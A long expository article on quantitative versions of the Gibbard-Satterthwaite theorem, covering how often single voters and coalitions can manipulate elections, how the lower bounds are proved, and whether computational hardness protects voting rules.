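| Mossel and Rácz, ε-far from the narrow class | 10^−288 | 10^−422 |
| 1/2^n | 10^−30 | 10^−3010 |

These figures are not estimates of how often people could manipulate a real rule. With 100 voters and three alternatives, the share under plurality is 14 per cent.

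For small electorates, the most general bound is weaker than the original Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. A hundred voters ranking four alternatives can produce 24^100 profiles, or about 10^138. The original theorem guarantees that at least one of them is manipulable, a share of about 10^−138, while the general bound guarantees a share of only 10^−288. The bound guarantees more than one manipulable profile only with about 230 voters or more.

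The bounds rule out exponential decay. A share of 1/2^n would be compatible with the most general bound up to about 1,200 voters, but would be far below it at 10,000. Any other exponential rate would also fall below the bound once the electorate is large enough.

Isaksson and colleagues have another bound that is much stronger when there are few alternatives. It replaces 10^4 m^30 with 2m^6(m!)², which is smaller up to m = 19 but grows faster than any polynomial in m. With 100 voters and four alternatives, it raises the guaranteed share for neutral rules from 10^−30 to 2 × 10^−15. The bound with 10^4 m^30 still matters because that factor is polynomial in m.

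The theorems are consistent with the upper bounds of order 1/√n for the common rules. A share of 1.47/√n, as under plurality with three alternatives, goes to zero as the electorate grows but stays far above 1/n^67. Economists who study the limit call plurality "asymptotically strategy-proof". Computer scientists usually call a probability negligible only if it falls faster than every inverse polynomial, so for them the same share is non-negligible. *Elections Can be Manipulated Often* uses "often" to mean non-negligible.

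### Can near-ties be rarer than 1/√n?

A better rule might still reduce the share from 1/√n to 1/n or 1/n², but not by making near-ties that rare. Suppose an odd number n of voters each vote for a or b, and consider any rule that elects each alternative at exactly half of the 2^n profiles. At some profiles a voter is pivotal, meaning that changing that voter's ballot changes the winner. In 1966 the mathematician L. H. Harper proved which sets of profiles of a given size have the fewest neighbours outside the set. Among sets that contain half of the profiles, the set where a has a majority is one of those with the fewest.

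The neighbours just outside this set are the C(n, (n−1)/2) profiles where a loses by one vote. By the same argument, at least as many profiles where a wins are one ballot away from a win for b. For any rule of this kind, therefore,

P(some voter is pivotal) ≥ 2 × C(n, (n−1)/2) / 2^n ≈ 1.6/√n,

or 1.6 per cent with 10,001 voters. Majority voting reaches this minimum, so no other balanced rule for two alternatives makes near-ties rarer. If the ballots are rankings, the constant changes but the rate does not.

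The expected number of pivotal voters, by contrast, is at least one when two winners are equally likely. This follows from a related theorem by J. H. Lindsey that counts pairs of neighbouring profiles with different winners, which Mossel (2020) uses in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*. A dictatorship reaches this minimum because the dictator is always the only pivotal voter. Under majority voting, the average is about 0.8√n, but voters are pivotal only in rare near-ties.

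Harper's theorem limits how rare pivotal voters can be, but those voters may have no reason to lie, as under majority voting between two alternatives. A rule with three or more alternatives might also have near-ties in which the pivotal voters usually like the result.

In *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion* (2023), Xia proved that the manipulable share for any Condorcet method is at least of order 1/√n, as Xia recounts in the later paper on coalitions. A rule with a lower rate must therefore sometimes reject an alternative that would beat every other one head to head.

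### Can computational difficulty protect a rule?

In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989), Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested another defence. Even if a successful lie exists, a voter may not be able to find it. They constructed a rule for which finding such a lie is NP-hard, and Bartholdi and Orlin (1991) proved the same for STV. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) repeats the idea in an analysis of leaderboards, arguing that manipulation is a real threat only if the best action is easy to compute.

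But NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, and a simple method might still work for most elections. Finding a manipulation is also hard only when there are many alternatives. With three, a voter who knows the other ballots can try all five false rankings, so the theorems for three alternatives are irrelevant to this debate. With 20 alternatives there are 2.4 × 10^18 rankings, too many to try.

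The bounds in the table from Isaksson and colleagues and from Mossel and Rácz apply to profiles where some voter can manipulate by rearranging at most four neighbouring alternatives on their ballot. With 20 alternatives, a ballot has 17 blocks of four neighbours, and each block can be rearranged in 23 ways. A voter therefore has at most 391 such lies to test, and needs only a quick way to calculate the winner after each one. Both papers conclude that computational hardness cannot hide manipulations "completely".

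Friedgut and colleagues gave three reasons why the approach might still have some value:

- The theorems assume uniformly random votes, and real votes may be far from uniform.
- The result of Isaksson and colleagues covers only neutral rules. Mossel and Rácz later removed this restriction.
- Manipulation may be easy for only a small fraction of voters, and hard or impossible for the rest.

The bounds are also too small to show that a real voter would find a lie quickly. They guarantee that easy lies exist at an inverse polynomial share of all profiles, but not that most manipulable profiles have one. If 1 per cent of profiles were manipulable and easy lies existed at only 10^−56 of all profiles, nearly every would-be manipulator could still face a hard search. Mossel's statement that "manipulation is easy on average" is true only if "easy" allows a success rate that is extremely low but still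 inverse polynomial. The theorems do rule out a proof that manipulation is almost always hard in the strict sense used in cryptography, where an attacker's chance of success must be negligible.

### Votes that are not uniformly random

No theorem of this kind can hold for every distribution of votes, since some distributions give positive probability only to profiles that nobody can manipulate. The bounds fail even when voters merely lean toward one candidate, because the probability of a manipulable profile under plurality then falls exponentially as the number of voters grows.

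The bounds extend to some other distributions. Friedgut and colleagues noted in 2008 that if a distribution gives every profile at least δ times its probability under impartial culture, the lower bound still holds when multiplied by δ. For example, if voters' rankings are uniformly random in one election out of ten and follow any pattern in the other nine, then δ is at least 0.1.

Impartial anonymous culture also satisfies the condition well enough. With three alternatives there are C(n+5, 5) equally likely tallies, and each corresponds to at most 6^n profiles. Each profile therefore has at least 1/C(n+5, 5) of the probability it would have if all profiles were equally likely. For 100 voters, the lower bound falls by a factor of at most 97 million. This factor grows only like n^5, so the share cannot be exponentially small under this model.

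But if each voter independently favours some rankings over others, the effects multiply across voters. Suppose each voter has the least popular of the six rankings with probability 15 per cent instead of 16.7 per cent. With n voters, a profile in which everyone has that ranking is then only 0.9^n times as likely as under the uniform distribution. For 10,000 voters, that factor is about 10^−458. The extended bound is then exponentially small, so it no longer rules out an exponential decline in the probability of manipulation as n grows.

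### Open questions

Mossel and Rácz wrote that their bounds are not tight and that they did not expect their methods to produce tight ones. Isaksson and colleagues were unsure whether the manipulable share has to fall as the number of alternatives grows, and they thought the correct bound might rise for neutral rules.

Later work has made more progress on particular kinds of rule than on the general bound. Mossel restated the general theorem in 2020 without improving its exponents. In 2023, Xia still listed improving on 1/n^67 and extending the result to groups of manipulators as future work. *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) cites only papers by Friedgut, Isaksson, Mossel and their co-authors as approximate versions of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem that relax immunity to manipulation. Xia's results give precise rates for many common rules when votes are not uniformly random,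 but they do not cover every rule that is far from trivial.

Under plurality, the expected number of voters who can manipulate grows like √n. Mossel and Rácz asked whether it grows at least that fast under every anonymous rule. It does not under some nearly trivial rules. With three alternatives, for example, the expected number under a unanimity rule with a status quo is n/3^n, which goes to zero. The question is therefore worth asking only about anonymous rules that are ε-far from trivial. For three alternatives, the expected number under such rules is at least a constant by the theorem of Friedgut and colleagues, a much weaker bound than √n.

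Two-candidate elections suggest why √n is a natural guess. Under an anonymous rule, the winner depends only on how many votes candidate a receives. With uniformly random votes, this total nearly always lies within a few multiples of √n of n/2. If both candidates have a fair chance of winning, the winner must change between two neighbouring totals in that range. Each of these totals has a probability of order 1/√n, and at each one about half of the voters are pivotal. The expected number of pivotal voters is therefore at least of order √n. Answering the question for three or more alternatives would require showing that enough of the pivotal voters prefer the winner they could bring about.

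## How are the lower bounds proved?

All the proofs treat profiles as points of a graph, with an edge between any two profiles that differ in one voter's ballot. A voting rule gives each profile a winner and so divides the graph into regions, one for each possible winner. A manipulation changes the winner by changing one ballot, so it crosses a border between two regions. The proofs have to show that these borders are large and that many of the profiles on them are manipulable.

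A large border does not by itself guarantee that a voter can manipulate, since majority voting between two alternatives also has a border and nobody can manipulate it. As in the proof of the original theorem, if a change of ballot switches the winner between a and b without changing their order on the ballot, one of the two profiles is manipulable. A change that switches the winner from a to b is harmless only if it also moves b from below a to above it.

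When only two winners are nearby, every border edge can be harmless in this way, but this is impossible where three regions meet. Suppose that changing two voters' ballots can produce three different winners, and that each of the two voters can affect the result. Fixing everyone else's ballots gives a voting rule for these two voters, which must have a manipulable profile by the original Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. The proofs for four or more alternatives work by finding many such meeting places. The proof for three alternatives uses Arrow's theorem instead.

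### Three alternatives: moving c

Friedgut and colleagues fix every voter's preference between a and b and vary only the position of c. Each voter can rank c above both, between them or below both, so each pattern of preferences between a and b allows 3^n profiles. To measure how much c's position matters, they draw two random profiles with the same pattern. M^{a,b} is the probability that a wins in the first and b wins in the second.

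Take the two-voter Borda election with alphabetical tie-breaking, and suppose voter 1 ranks a above b while voter 2 ranks b above a. The winners are:

| | Voter 2: c, b, a | Voter 2: b, c, a | Voter 2: b, a, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1: c, a, b** | c | c | a |
| **Voter 1: a, c, b** | c | a | a |
| **Voter 1: a, b, c** | a | b | a |

Here a wins at five of the nine profiles and b at one, so two random draws give first a and then b with probability 5/81. The probability is the same if the two voters swap their preferences between a and b. If both voters prefer a to b, b never wins, and if both prefer b to a, a never wins, so the probability is 0 in both cases. Averaging over the four patterns gives an M^{a,b} of 10/324, or about 3 per cent.

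Suppose one voter moves c down and the winner changes from a to another alternative t. If the voter's old ranking has t above a, the move is a manipulation. If it has a above t, so does the new ranking, because moving c down cannot put t above a. A voter who sincerely holds the new ranking then gains by moving c back up. The same reasoning applies when the winner changes from b, so every downward move of c that leaves a's region or b's region gives a manipulation. The table contains three such moves, two from a to b and one from b to a.

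Let A and B be the sets of profiles, within one pattern, at which a and b win. Friedgut and colleagues prove that

(downward moves out of A) + (downward moves out of B) ≥ |A| × |B| / 3^n.

In the table, the left side is 3 and the right side is 5/9.

The proof changes A one voter at a time, replacing profiles with ones where c is lower on that voter's ballot, wherever those are not already in the set. The set keeps its size, and by the end, moving c down on any ballot of a profile in the set gives another profile in the set. The number of profiles that are new to the set is at most the number of downward moves out of the original A. The proof then does the same to B. An inequality that T. E. Harris proved in 1960 implies that two sets with this property overlap at least as much as independent sets of the same sizes would, so they share at least |A| × |B| / 3^n profiles. The original A and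 B had no profile in common, because a rule elects only one winner. Each shared profile is therefore new to at least one of the sets, which gives the inequality.

Averaging over all patterns then gives

M^{a,b} ≤ 6 (M_1 + M_2 + … + M_n),

where M_i is voter i's manipulation power. The 6 arises because a random ballot keeps the order of a and b half of the time, and then puts c in a given position a third of the time. For two-voter Borda, the right side is 39 per cent, far above the actual 3 per cent. If manipulation is rare, however, the inequality shows that c's position can rarely decide between a and b.

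### From winners to pairwise preferences

Arrow's theorem is about comparing alternatives in pairs, but a voting rule only names a winner, so the second step of the proof builds pairwise comparisons from the rule. To compare a with b at a given profile, we count how often each wins among all the profiles in which every voter orders a and b the same way as in the given one. Society is defined to prefer whichever wins more often, and one fixed voter's preference breaks ties. In the table above, a wins at five profiles and b at one, so society prefers a.

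By construction, this comparison depends only on how the voters rank a and b, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The comparisons may still form a cycle, in which society prefers a to b, b to c and c to a.

But cycles are rare if manipulation is rare. A cycle can occur only at a profile where the rule elects an alternative that loses one of its comparisons, such as the profile in the table where b wins. At every other profile, the winner beats both rivals, which rules out a cycle.

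For one pattern, let p_a and p_b be the shares of profiles at which a and b win. The share at which the rule elects the loser of the comparison is the smaller of the two. The pattern's contribution to M^{a,b} is p_a × p_b, which is at least the square of that smaller share. Since an average of squares is never less than the square of the average, the overall probability of electing the loser of the comparison between a and b is at most the square root of M^{a,b}. There are three pairs, so

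P(cycle) ≤ 3 √(6 (M_1 + M_2 + … + M_n)).

The square root makes this a weak bound. It is below 1 only when the manipulation powers add up to less than 1/54, and for two-voter Borda they add up to more than three times that.

### Arrow's theorem and its quantitative versions

Arrow's theorem covers any method that compares three or more alternatives in pairs, using only the voters' preferences between the two alternatives in each pair. If the method follows unanimous preferences and is not a dictatorship, at least one profile produces a cycle.

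Mossel gives a short proof for three alternatives when the same function f is used for all three comparisons. Each voter answers three questions: is a better than b, is b better than c, and is c better than a? Three yeses or three noes would form a cycle, so no voter gives those answers. Every other combination corresponds to a ranking. For each question, f turns the voters' answers into society's answer.

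Suppose that f depends on at least two voters, 1 and 2. Choose the answers as follows:

- On the first question, voters 2 to n answer in such a way that voter 1's answer decides the result.
- On the second, everyone except voter 2 answers in such a way that voter 2's answer decides the result.
- On the third, voter 1 gives the opposite of their second answer, and everyone else gives the opposite of their first.

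Every voter has now given opposite answers to two questions, so each voter's answers form a possible ranking, however voter 1 answers the first question and voter 2 the second. The result of the third question is already fixed. Voter 1 can make the first result match it, and voter 2 can make the second result match it, which produces a cycle. To avoid cycles, f must depend on at most one voter. It cannot be constant, because it would then give the same answer to all three questions, which is also a cycle. The outcome must therefore be a dictator's ranking or its reverse.

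If the three comparisons may use different functions, one more way to avoid cycles is to always put the same alternative at the top or always put it at the bottom.

A quantitative version has to show that a method far from all these exceptions often produces cycles. Gil Kalai (2002) proved that if a neutral method for three alternatives is at least ε away from every dictatorship and reversed dictatorship, the probability of a cycle is at least a constant times ε. Mossel (2009) proved a version without assuming neutrality, but with a bound of only exp(−C/ε^21), which is exp(−C × 10^21) at ε = 0.1. Keller's *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2012) improved the bound to Cε³ and showed that this is tight up to logarithmic factors.

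An example of the kind Keller uses shows why the bound cannot be proportional to ε. Suppose society always prefers a to b. It prefers b to c only if an exceptionally large majority of voters does, which happens with probability ε, and the same goes for c over a. Society's ranking is then nearly always a, c, b, and the method is only about ε away from one that always puts a first. A cycle requires both exceptional majorities. But only a third of the voters who rank b above c also rank c above a, so each majority makes the other less likely, and the probability of both is only about ε³.

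If a rule is ε-far from the wide class of trivial rules, the comparisons built from it cannot be close to any of the exceptions in Keller's theorem. If they were close to a dictator's ranking, for example, the rule would nearly always elect the dictator's favourite. If they nearly always put a at the bottom, a would almost never win. A rule close to a reversed dictatorship would elect one voter's last choice nearly every time, and that voter could easily manipulate it. By Keller's theorem, the probability of a cycle is therefore at least of order ε³. This probability is also at most 3√6 times the square root of the summed manipulation powers, so the sum is at least of order ε⁶, which completes the proof for three alternatives. For neutral rules, Kalai's lower bound of order ε on the probability of a cycle gives a bound of order ε² on the sum in the same way.

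The tiny constant in the general bound also comes from this last step. Keller uses Mossel's exponential bound for methods that are more than a fixed distance from the exceptions. Another version of Mossel's bound is ε³/(36,000n³). Using it instead gives a sum of at least a constant times ε^6/n^6. This constant is much larger, so the resulting bound is better for electorates that are not enormous.

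Friedgut and colleagues could not extend the first step to more alternatives. With three alternatives, once a voter's order of a and b is fixed, c can go in three positions, which form a single scale. With four, c and d can be placed around a and b in twelve ways, which do not form a single scale. Xia and Conitzer needed their extra conditions on the rule to generalize this step.

### Four or more alternatives: paths between two borders

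Isaksson and colleagues work directly with the borders instead of using Arrow's theorem. They first show that at least two borders are large. A voter's influence on the pair a and b is the probability that a wins at a random profile but b wins after that voter draws a new random ballot.

If an alternative's chance of winning is well away from 0 and 1, and the voters redraw their ballots one after another, they end up with an entirely new random profile. There is then a fair chance that the alternative wins at only one of the old and new profiles, in which case some single redraw must have changed whether it wins. At least one of the n voters therefore has an influence of order 1/n or more on some pair of alternatives. If only one voter had this much influence, the rule would be close to ignoring everyone else, which the theorem excludes. So there must be two such voters, i and j, with large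 influence on two different pairs.

So far the argument applies to any rule that is ε-far from the wide class. Isaksson and colleagues use neutrality to choose the pairs of alternatives. Under a neutral rule, a voter has the same influence on every pair. With at least four alternatives, the proof can therefore use a and b for voter i, and c and d for voter j, so that the pairs don't overlap. Each influence is at least ε/(n m²(m − 1)).

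The next step is to connect the two borders by the method of canonical paths, a technique from the theory of Markov chains. As a simple example, suppose n voters choose between two alternatives, a and b, under a rule that elects each at half of the 2^n profiles. There are 2^(n−1) × 2^(n−1) ways to pair a profile where a wins with one where b wins. For each pair, a path leads from the first profile to the second by changing the ballots in order, from voter 1 to voter n. Every path must cross the border between the profiles where a wins and those where b wins.

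At an edge where voter k's ballot changes, voters before k already have their final ballots and voters after k still have their original ones. Only the original ballots of the earlier voters and the final ballots of the later ones are unknown, which leaves 2^(n−1) possible paths through the edge. The border must therefore contain at least 2^(n−1) edges.

Isaksson and colleagues draw paths between border edges instead of single profiles. At the start of each path is a pair of profiles that differ only in voter i's ballot and elect a and b. At the end is a pair that differ only in voter j's ballot and elect c and d. Both profiles in the pair change together along the way:

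1. One at a time, the voters other than i and j adopt their final ballots, except that a and b stay in their original order.
2. Voters i and j switch to their final ballots in a single step.
3. One at a time, the other voters swap a and b where necessary, which leaves the order of c and d alone.

The winners are a and b at the start and c and d at the end, so they must change at some step. If the winner switches between a and b during the first stage, the ballot change has kept the order of a and b, so one of the profiles is manipulable. The same is true of a switch between c and d during the third stage. Otherwise, at some step, either a third winner appears or the winners jump directly from a and b to c and d. The four profiles around that step differ only in two voters' ballots and have at least three winners between them. Each of the two voters can change the result, so neither is a dictator.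 The original theorem, applied to these two voters, guarantees a manipulable profile nearby.

### Counting the paths

Every path thus leads to a manipulable profile, but many paths may lead to the same one. Each border contains at least

ε/(n m²(m − 1)) × (m!)^(n+1)

edges, and the number of paths is the product of the two borders' sizes. At most 2n(m!)^(n+4) paths can share a manipulable profile. There are fewer than 2n steps at which it could have been found, and (m!)² possible ballots for the two voters involved at that step. A point on the path reveals most of the information about its ends, because nearly every voter's ballot there matches one end, apart from the order of a and b. This leaves (m!)^n possibilities for the first profile at each end, taken together, and at most (m!)² for the second ones. Dividing the number of paths by this limit shows that the share of manipulable profiles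 is at least

ε² / (2n³ m^6 (m!)²).

Each border accounts for one factor of n, and the length of the paths accounts for the third.

The factor (m!)² arises because the two voters at the meeting place may submit any ranking. To remove it, Isaksson and colleagues use a graph with fewer edges, which joins two profiles only if they differ by one voter's swap of two neighbouring alternatives. Paths in this graph move alternatives one place at a time. Near the meeting place, they bring the relevant alternatives into a block of at most four on each of the two ballots. The original theorem then applies to the two voters' rankings of this block. There are at most 24² = 576 pairs of such rankings, however many alternatives the election has.

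The final bound loses a factor of m^30. In the new graph, each border's guaranteed share is of order ε/(n m^7), so the two borders together account for m^14. The other m^16 comes from the number of paths that can share a manipulable profile. Isaksson and colleagues suspect that their bound is not tight, as often happens with canonical paths. The count assumes that as many paths as possible pass through each manipulable profile, but they may be spread much more evenly.

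### Dropping neutrality

Without neutrality, the two large borders may share an alternative. For example, voter 1 might have a large influence on a and b, and voter 2 on a and c. The paths no longer work, because swapping a and b on a ballot can change the order of a and c.

Mossel and Rácz instead look for profiles that lie on both borders. At such a profile a wins, but voter 1 could elect b and voter 2 could elect c. The original theorem then gives a manipulable profile that differs from this one only in those two voters' ballots. But each border may contain only a small share of all profiles, so the two may not overlap.

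To deal with this, Mossel and Rácz again fix the voters' preferences between two alternatives. They call the set of all profiles with the same pattern of these preferences a fiber. The nine profiles in the Borda table form a fiber for a and b. A fiber is "large" if nearly all of its profiles lie on the border, with exceptions making up at most a fraction ε³/(4n³m^9) of it, and "small" otherwise. Every fiber for a and b contains the same number of profiles, so "large" and "small" describe only the share that lies on the border.

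Suppose first that large fibers hold a substantial part of both borders. Whether a profile belongs to a large fiber for a and b depends only on the pattern of preferences between a and b. For the other border, it depends only on the pattern between a and c. These patterns are correlated, because a voter who ranks a above b also ranks a above c with probability 2/3. The correlation is 1/3 when each preference is written as +1 or −1.

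Could the two collections of large fibers avoid each other? An inequality that Christer Borell proved in 1982, known as reverse hypercontractivity, limits how far this is possible. Let x and y be two random patterns of n preferences. Each is uniformly random, and the two have correlation ρ for each voter, independently of the other voters. If S and T are sets of patterns that each have probability at least p, then

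P(x is in S and y is in T) ≥ p^(2/(1−ρ)).

With no correlation, the bound is p², as for independent events. With a correlation of 1/3, it is p³. Two events that each have a probability of 1 per cent then occur together with a probability of at least one in a million, compared with one in 10,000 if they were independent. Keller's example with the two exceptional majorities comes close to this minimum. As ρ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, because at ρ = 1 the two patterns are identical and cannot lie in two disjoint sets. The bound does not depend on the number of voters, so it does not become exponentially small in a large electorate.

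In this proof, p is ε/(n m³), so at least ε³/(n³m^9) of all profiles lie in large fibers of both borders. Mossel and Rácz defined large fibers so that at most a quarter of that amount can be missing from each border. At least half of that amount therefore lies on both borders, and each of these profiles has a manipulable profile nearby.

### When the fibers are small

Now suppose that small fibers contain a substantial part of the border between a and b. In each of these fibers, a noticeable share of the profiles is off the border, so the set of profiles on the border has its own edge within the fiber. By isoperimetric results, this edge is fairly large.

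At a profile on this edge, a wins and voter 1 could elect b. Some voter can also take the profile off the border by changing their ballot without changing the order of a and b. If this is someone other than voter 1, either the winner switches between a and b or a third candidate wins. In the first case there is a manipulation, because the voter ranks a and b the same way on both ballots. In the second, the original theorem applies to voter 1 and the other voter.

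If voter 1 can leave the border, they can elect a third alternative by changing only their own ballot. This need not lead to a manipulation, because voter 1 may be a dictator while the others' ballots stay fixed. Suppose voter 1's favourite wins if most of voters 3 to n rank a above b, and voter 2's favourite wins otherwise. This rule is far from a dictatorship, but at about half of all profiles voter 1 gets their first choice and has no reason to lie. The manipulations occur when voters 3 to n are almost evenly divided. One of them can then make voter 2's favourite win instead of voter 1's, and may prefer that outcome.

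Mossel and Rácz prove a similar result in general. Because the rule is ε-far from a dictatorship, at most a fraction 1 − ε of the other voters' possible ballot combinations make voter 1 a dictator. The set of these combinations therefore has a border too, and every point on that border has a manipulable profile nearby.

### A theorem for one voter

This argument considers all m! ballots that voter 1 could submit, so factorials reappear in the bound. To get a bound that is polynomial in m, Mossel and Rácz can examine only a limited number of changes to each ballot, such as rearrangements of a few neighbouring alternatives. They may then find only a local dictator. A voter is a local dictator on a, b and c if these three are next to each other on the voter's ballot and, in each of their six possible orders, the one the voter ranks highest of the three wins. The voter may have no such power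 when the three alternatives are further apart.

To deal with local dictators, Mossel and Rácz prove a quantitative theorem for rules with a single voter and then adapt its proof to larger electorates. The one-voter theorem is not obvious, because the rule can assign any winner to each of the voter's m! rankings. They assume that manipulation is rare and try to identify the fixed set of alternatives from which the rule nearly always elects the voter's favourite.

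The proof starts with a pair of alternatives, a and b, with a large border, and shows that the voter must often be a local dictator on a, b and some third alternative. The voter can then move these three to the top of the ballot, one place at a time. If raising the winner on the ballot ever made it lose, the voter could manipulate. So if manipulation is rare, the voter usually remains a local dictator when the three reach the top.

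Say that an alternative c passes if, among the rankings that begin with a, b, c, more than a fraction 1 − ε/(100m) make the voter a local dictator on these three. Let K contain a, b and every alternative that passes. If none passes, the rankings that make the voter a local dictator have a large border, and there are manipulable rankings close to it. If at least one passes and manipulation is rare, then any member of K wins almost every time the voter ranks it first, and alternatives outside K almost never win. The rule therefore nearly always elects the voter's favourite from K. This contradicts the assumption that the rule is ε-far from every rule of that kind, so manipulation cannot be rare.

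The same argument works for voter 1 when there are more voters, except that the border of the local dictatorships may involve another voter's ballot. In that case, the original Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to the two voters and a block of at most four alternatives.

### Where the 67th power comes from

The argument so far gives the bound with n^7, for rules that are ε-far from the wide class. A final step replaces the wide class with the narrow one. Suppose a rule is within α of the wide class. Mossel and Rácz show that either its manipulable share is at least α, or its distance from the narrow class is less than

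100 n^4 m^8 α^(1/3).

If the rule is close to one that depends on a single voter, this follows from the one-voter theorem, and the cube root appears because that theorem's bound contains ε³. If the rule is close to one with two possible winners, the proof depends on whether it is monotone, and uses a result on testing monotonicity by Oded Goldreich and colleagues. They showed that if a rule for two alternatives differs from every monotone rule at a fraction δ or more of the preference patterns, at least a fraction δ/n of the pairs of neighbouring patterns violate monotonicity. At each violation, a voter can help an alternative win by ranking it lower.

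To combine the two results, Mossel and Rácz set α to ε³/(10^6 n^12 m^24), which makes the distance above exactly ε. A rule that is ε-far from the narrow class must then either have a manipulable share of at least α, or be more than α away from the wide class. In the second case the earlier bound applies, with α in place of ε:

α^5/(10^9 n^7 m^46) = ε^15/(10^39 n^67 m^166).

The fifth power turns n^12 into n^60 and m^24 into m^120. The powers of n accumulate as follows, along the branch of the proof that gives the weakest bound:

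| Step | Factor lost |
|---|---|
| Finding a voter with a large influence | n |
| Separating large fibers from small ones | n³ |
| Moving to the edge of the border within small fibers | n |
| Moving to the border of the local dictatorships | n |
| Allowing for several profiles that lead to the same manipulable one | n |
| Replacing the wide class with the narrow one | n^60 |
| **Total** | **n^67** |

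Each step uses a bound that holds even for the worst rule for that step, and the losses multiply even though no single rule has to be the worst at every step. For example, a voter's influence on a pair of candidates under plurality is of order 1/√n, but the first step guarantees only 1/n. Reverse hypercontractivity then cubes this lost factor of √n, which becomes a factor of n^1.5 in the threshold for large fibers. Mossel and Rácz did not try to reduce such losses, because a polynomial bound of any degree was enough to settle the conjecture of Friedgut and colleagues.

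## How large must a group be before it can manipulate?

The results so far concern one voter who lies while everyone else votes honestly. Voters who lie together can overturn larger leads. In a coalitional manipulation, the members of a group cast false ballots while everyone else votes honestly, and every member prefers the new winner to the one honest voting would have produced. How large the group must be depends on the winner's lead, which again depends on how people vote.

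### Groups of about √n voters

Under impartial culture, leads are of order √n. With plurality and three candidates, the winner is ahead of the runner-up by about 0.49√n votes on average, or 49 votes out of 10,000. Each supporter of the third candidate who switches to the runner-up cuts this lead by one, so a group of B can overturn B times as many different leads as a single voter can. As long as B is small compared with √n,

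P(some group of B voters can manipulate) ≈ 1.47B/√n.

For larger groups the probability levels off towards 1, and a normal approximation gives these figures:

| Size of the group | 10,000 voters | 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 89% | 14% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 89% |

The share of elections that a group of B voters can manipulate depends only on the ratio of B to √n, where n is the total number of voters. A group of √n voters can manipulate 89 per cent of elections. Such a group makes up 1 per cent of an electorate of 10,000 and 0.1 per cent of an electorate of a million.

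As Xia recounts, Peleg remarked in a 1979 footnote that manipulation also becomes rare for groups that grow more slowly than √n. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) proved the same for scoring rules when some voters' ballots count for more than others'. In 2008 Xia and Conitzer extended the result to generalized scoring rules, which include nearly all familiar rules, and also covered larger groups. They assumed that voters draw their rankings independently from one distribution that meets certain conditions. A group of n^α voters then succeeds with probability at most of order n^(α−1/2) if α is below 1/2, and with probability close to 1 if α is above 1/2. With a million voters, α = 0.4 means a group of about 250, and α = 0.6 means about 4,000.

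That left open what happens when the group's size is on the order of √n. Mossel and colleagues showed that a group of c√n voters goes smoothly from powerless to powerful as c grows. In the plurality example, the probability is 14 per cent at c = 0.1, 60 per cent at c = 0.5, 89 per cent at c = 1 and 99.8 per cent at c = 2.

Xia's theorem for a single voter is a special case of a result for groups of every size. Under impartial culture and the same list of common rules, the probability that some group of at most B voters can manipulate is

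Θ(min(B/√n, 1)).

Each extra member adds an amount of order 1/√n to the probability that the group can manipulate, until the group's size reaches order √n. The probability that a group of B voters can elect the candidate who would otherwise come last is of order (B/√n)^(m−1), where m is the number of candidates. With three candidates, doubling a small group therefore roughly quadruples this probability, so each new member adds more than the one before.

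### When one candidate has a real lead

The √n threshold applies only if the expected result is a tie. Suppose instead that each voter independently has a 45 per cent chance of ranking a first, 35 per cent for b and 20 per cent for c, and that three-quarters of c's supporters prefer b to a. Under plurality, a then leads b by about 10 per cent of all votes, so a group of c's supporters can elect b only if it contains about 10 per cent of all voters.

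With 10,000 voters, the expected lead is 1,000 and its standard deviation is 89. A group of 700 can elect b in only about one election in 2,500, while a group of 1,300 can do so in all but about one in 2,500. With a million voters, a group of 90,000 has practically no chance, and one of 110,000 is practically certain to succeed. The threshold is a fixed share of the electorate, and the chance of success rises more abruptly around it as the electorate grows.

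Xia proves that this pattern holds generally in the semi-random model. If some mixture of the distributions permitted to the adversary lies on a boundary between winners where manipulation is possible, the probability of manipulation reaches its full order of magnitude once the group has order √n members. If every mixture is a fixed distance from such a boundary, but a large enough group could cover that distance, the probability stays exponentially small until the group reaches a certain share of all voters. The theorem does not cover groups almost exactly at that share.

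If the size of the lead is uncertain, a group's chance of being able to manipulate is roughly proportional to its share of the electorate. Under impartial anonymous culture, a small group of B voters in an electorate of n can manipulate plurality with probability about 3.06B/n. A hundred voters among 10,000 could therefore manipulate about 3 per cent of elections, compared with 89 per cent under impartial culture.

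Groups of a fixed size seem to have similarly modest odds in the U.S. House elections whose margins Gelman and colleagues collected. The margin was below 1,000 votes in 2.8 per cent of those elections, so a bloc of 1,000 people who would otherwise have voted for a third candidate could have changed the result in at most that share.

### Coalitions of any size

Much of the research on coalitions sets no limit on their size and asks only whether the voters who prefer some other candidate to the winner could elect that candidate. Green-Armytage (2011), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, gives an example that he likens to the contest between George W. Bush, Al Gore and Ralph Nader. For every 100 voters,

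- 49 rank Bush, Gore, Nader;
- 24 rank Gore, Bush, Nader;
- 24 rank Gore, Nader, Bush;
- 3 rank Nader, Gore, Bush.

Under plurality, Bush wins with 49 votes to Gore's 48. If Nader's supporters vote for Gore, Gore wins with 51. Green-Armytage calls this strategy "compromising", because voters move a second choice up to get it elected.

Under Borda, honest ballots elect Gore by 148 points to Bush's 122. But if all 49 Bush supporters move Gore to last place, Gore's score falls to 99 and Bush wins. This strategy, called burying, also works under maximin.

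Instant-runoff voting eliminates Nader first, and Gore then beats Bush by 51 to 49. Bush's supporters could change this only by getting Gore eliminated first, which would require Bush and Nader to each have at least as many votes as Gore's 48. Bush's supporters have only 49 votes to divide between the two, and Nader has only three votes without theirs, so no coalition can manipulate this election.

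In a city of 100,000 voters with these proportions, Gore trails Bush by 1,000 votes under plurality. No single voter can change the winner, but 1,000 of Nader's 3,000 supporters could tie the race by switching to Gore, and one or two more could break the tie.

Under impartial culture, the gap between one voter and a coalition is even larger. Green-Armytage simulated 10,000 elections with three candidates and 999 voters, and found that a coalition could manipulate practically all of them under plurality, Borda and maximin. A single voter could manipulate only about 4.7 per cent under plurality and 2.7 per cent under Borda, according to the formulas for large electorates. A plurality winner has only about a third of the first places in such an election, while nearly half of all voters prefer the runner-up to the winner and can elect the runner-up by voting together.

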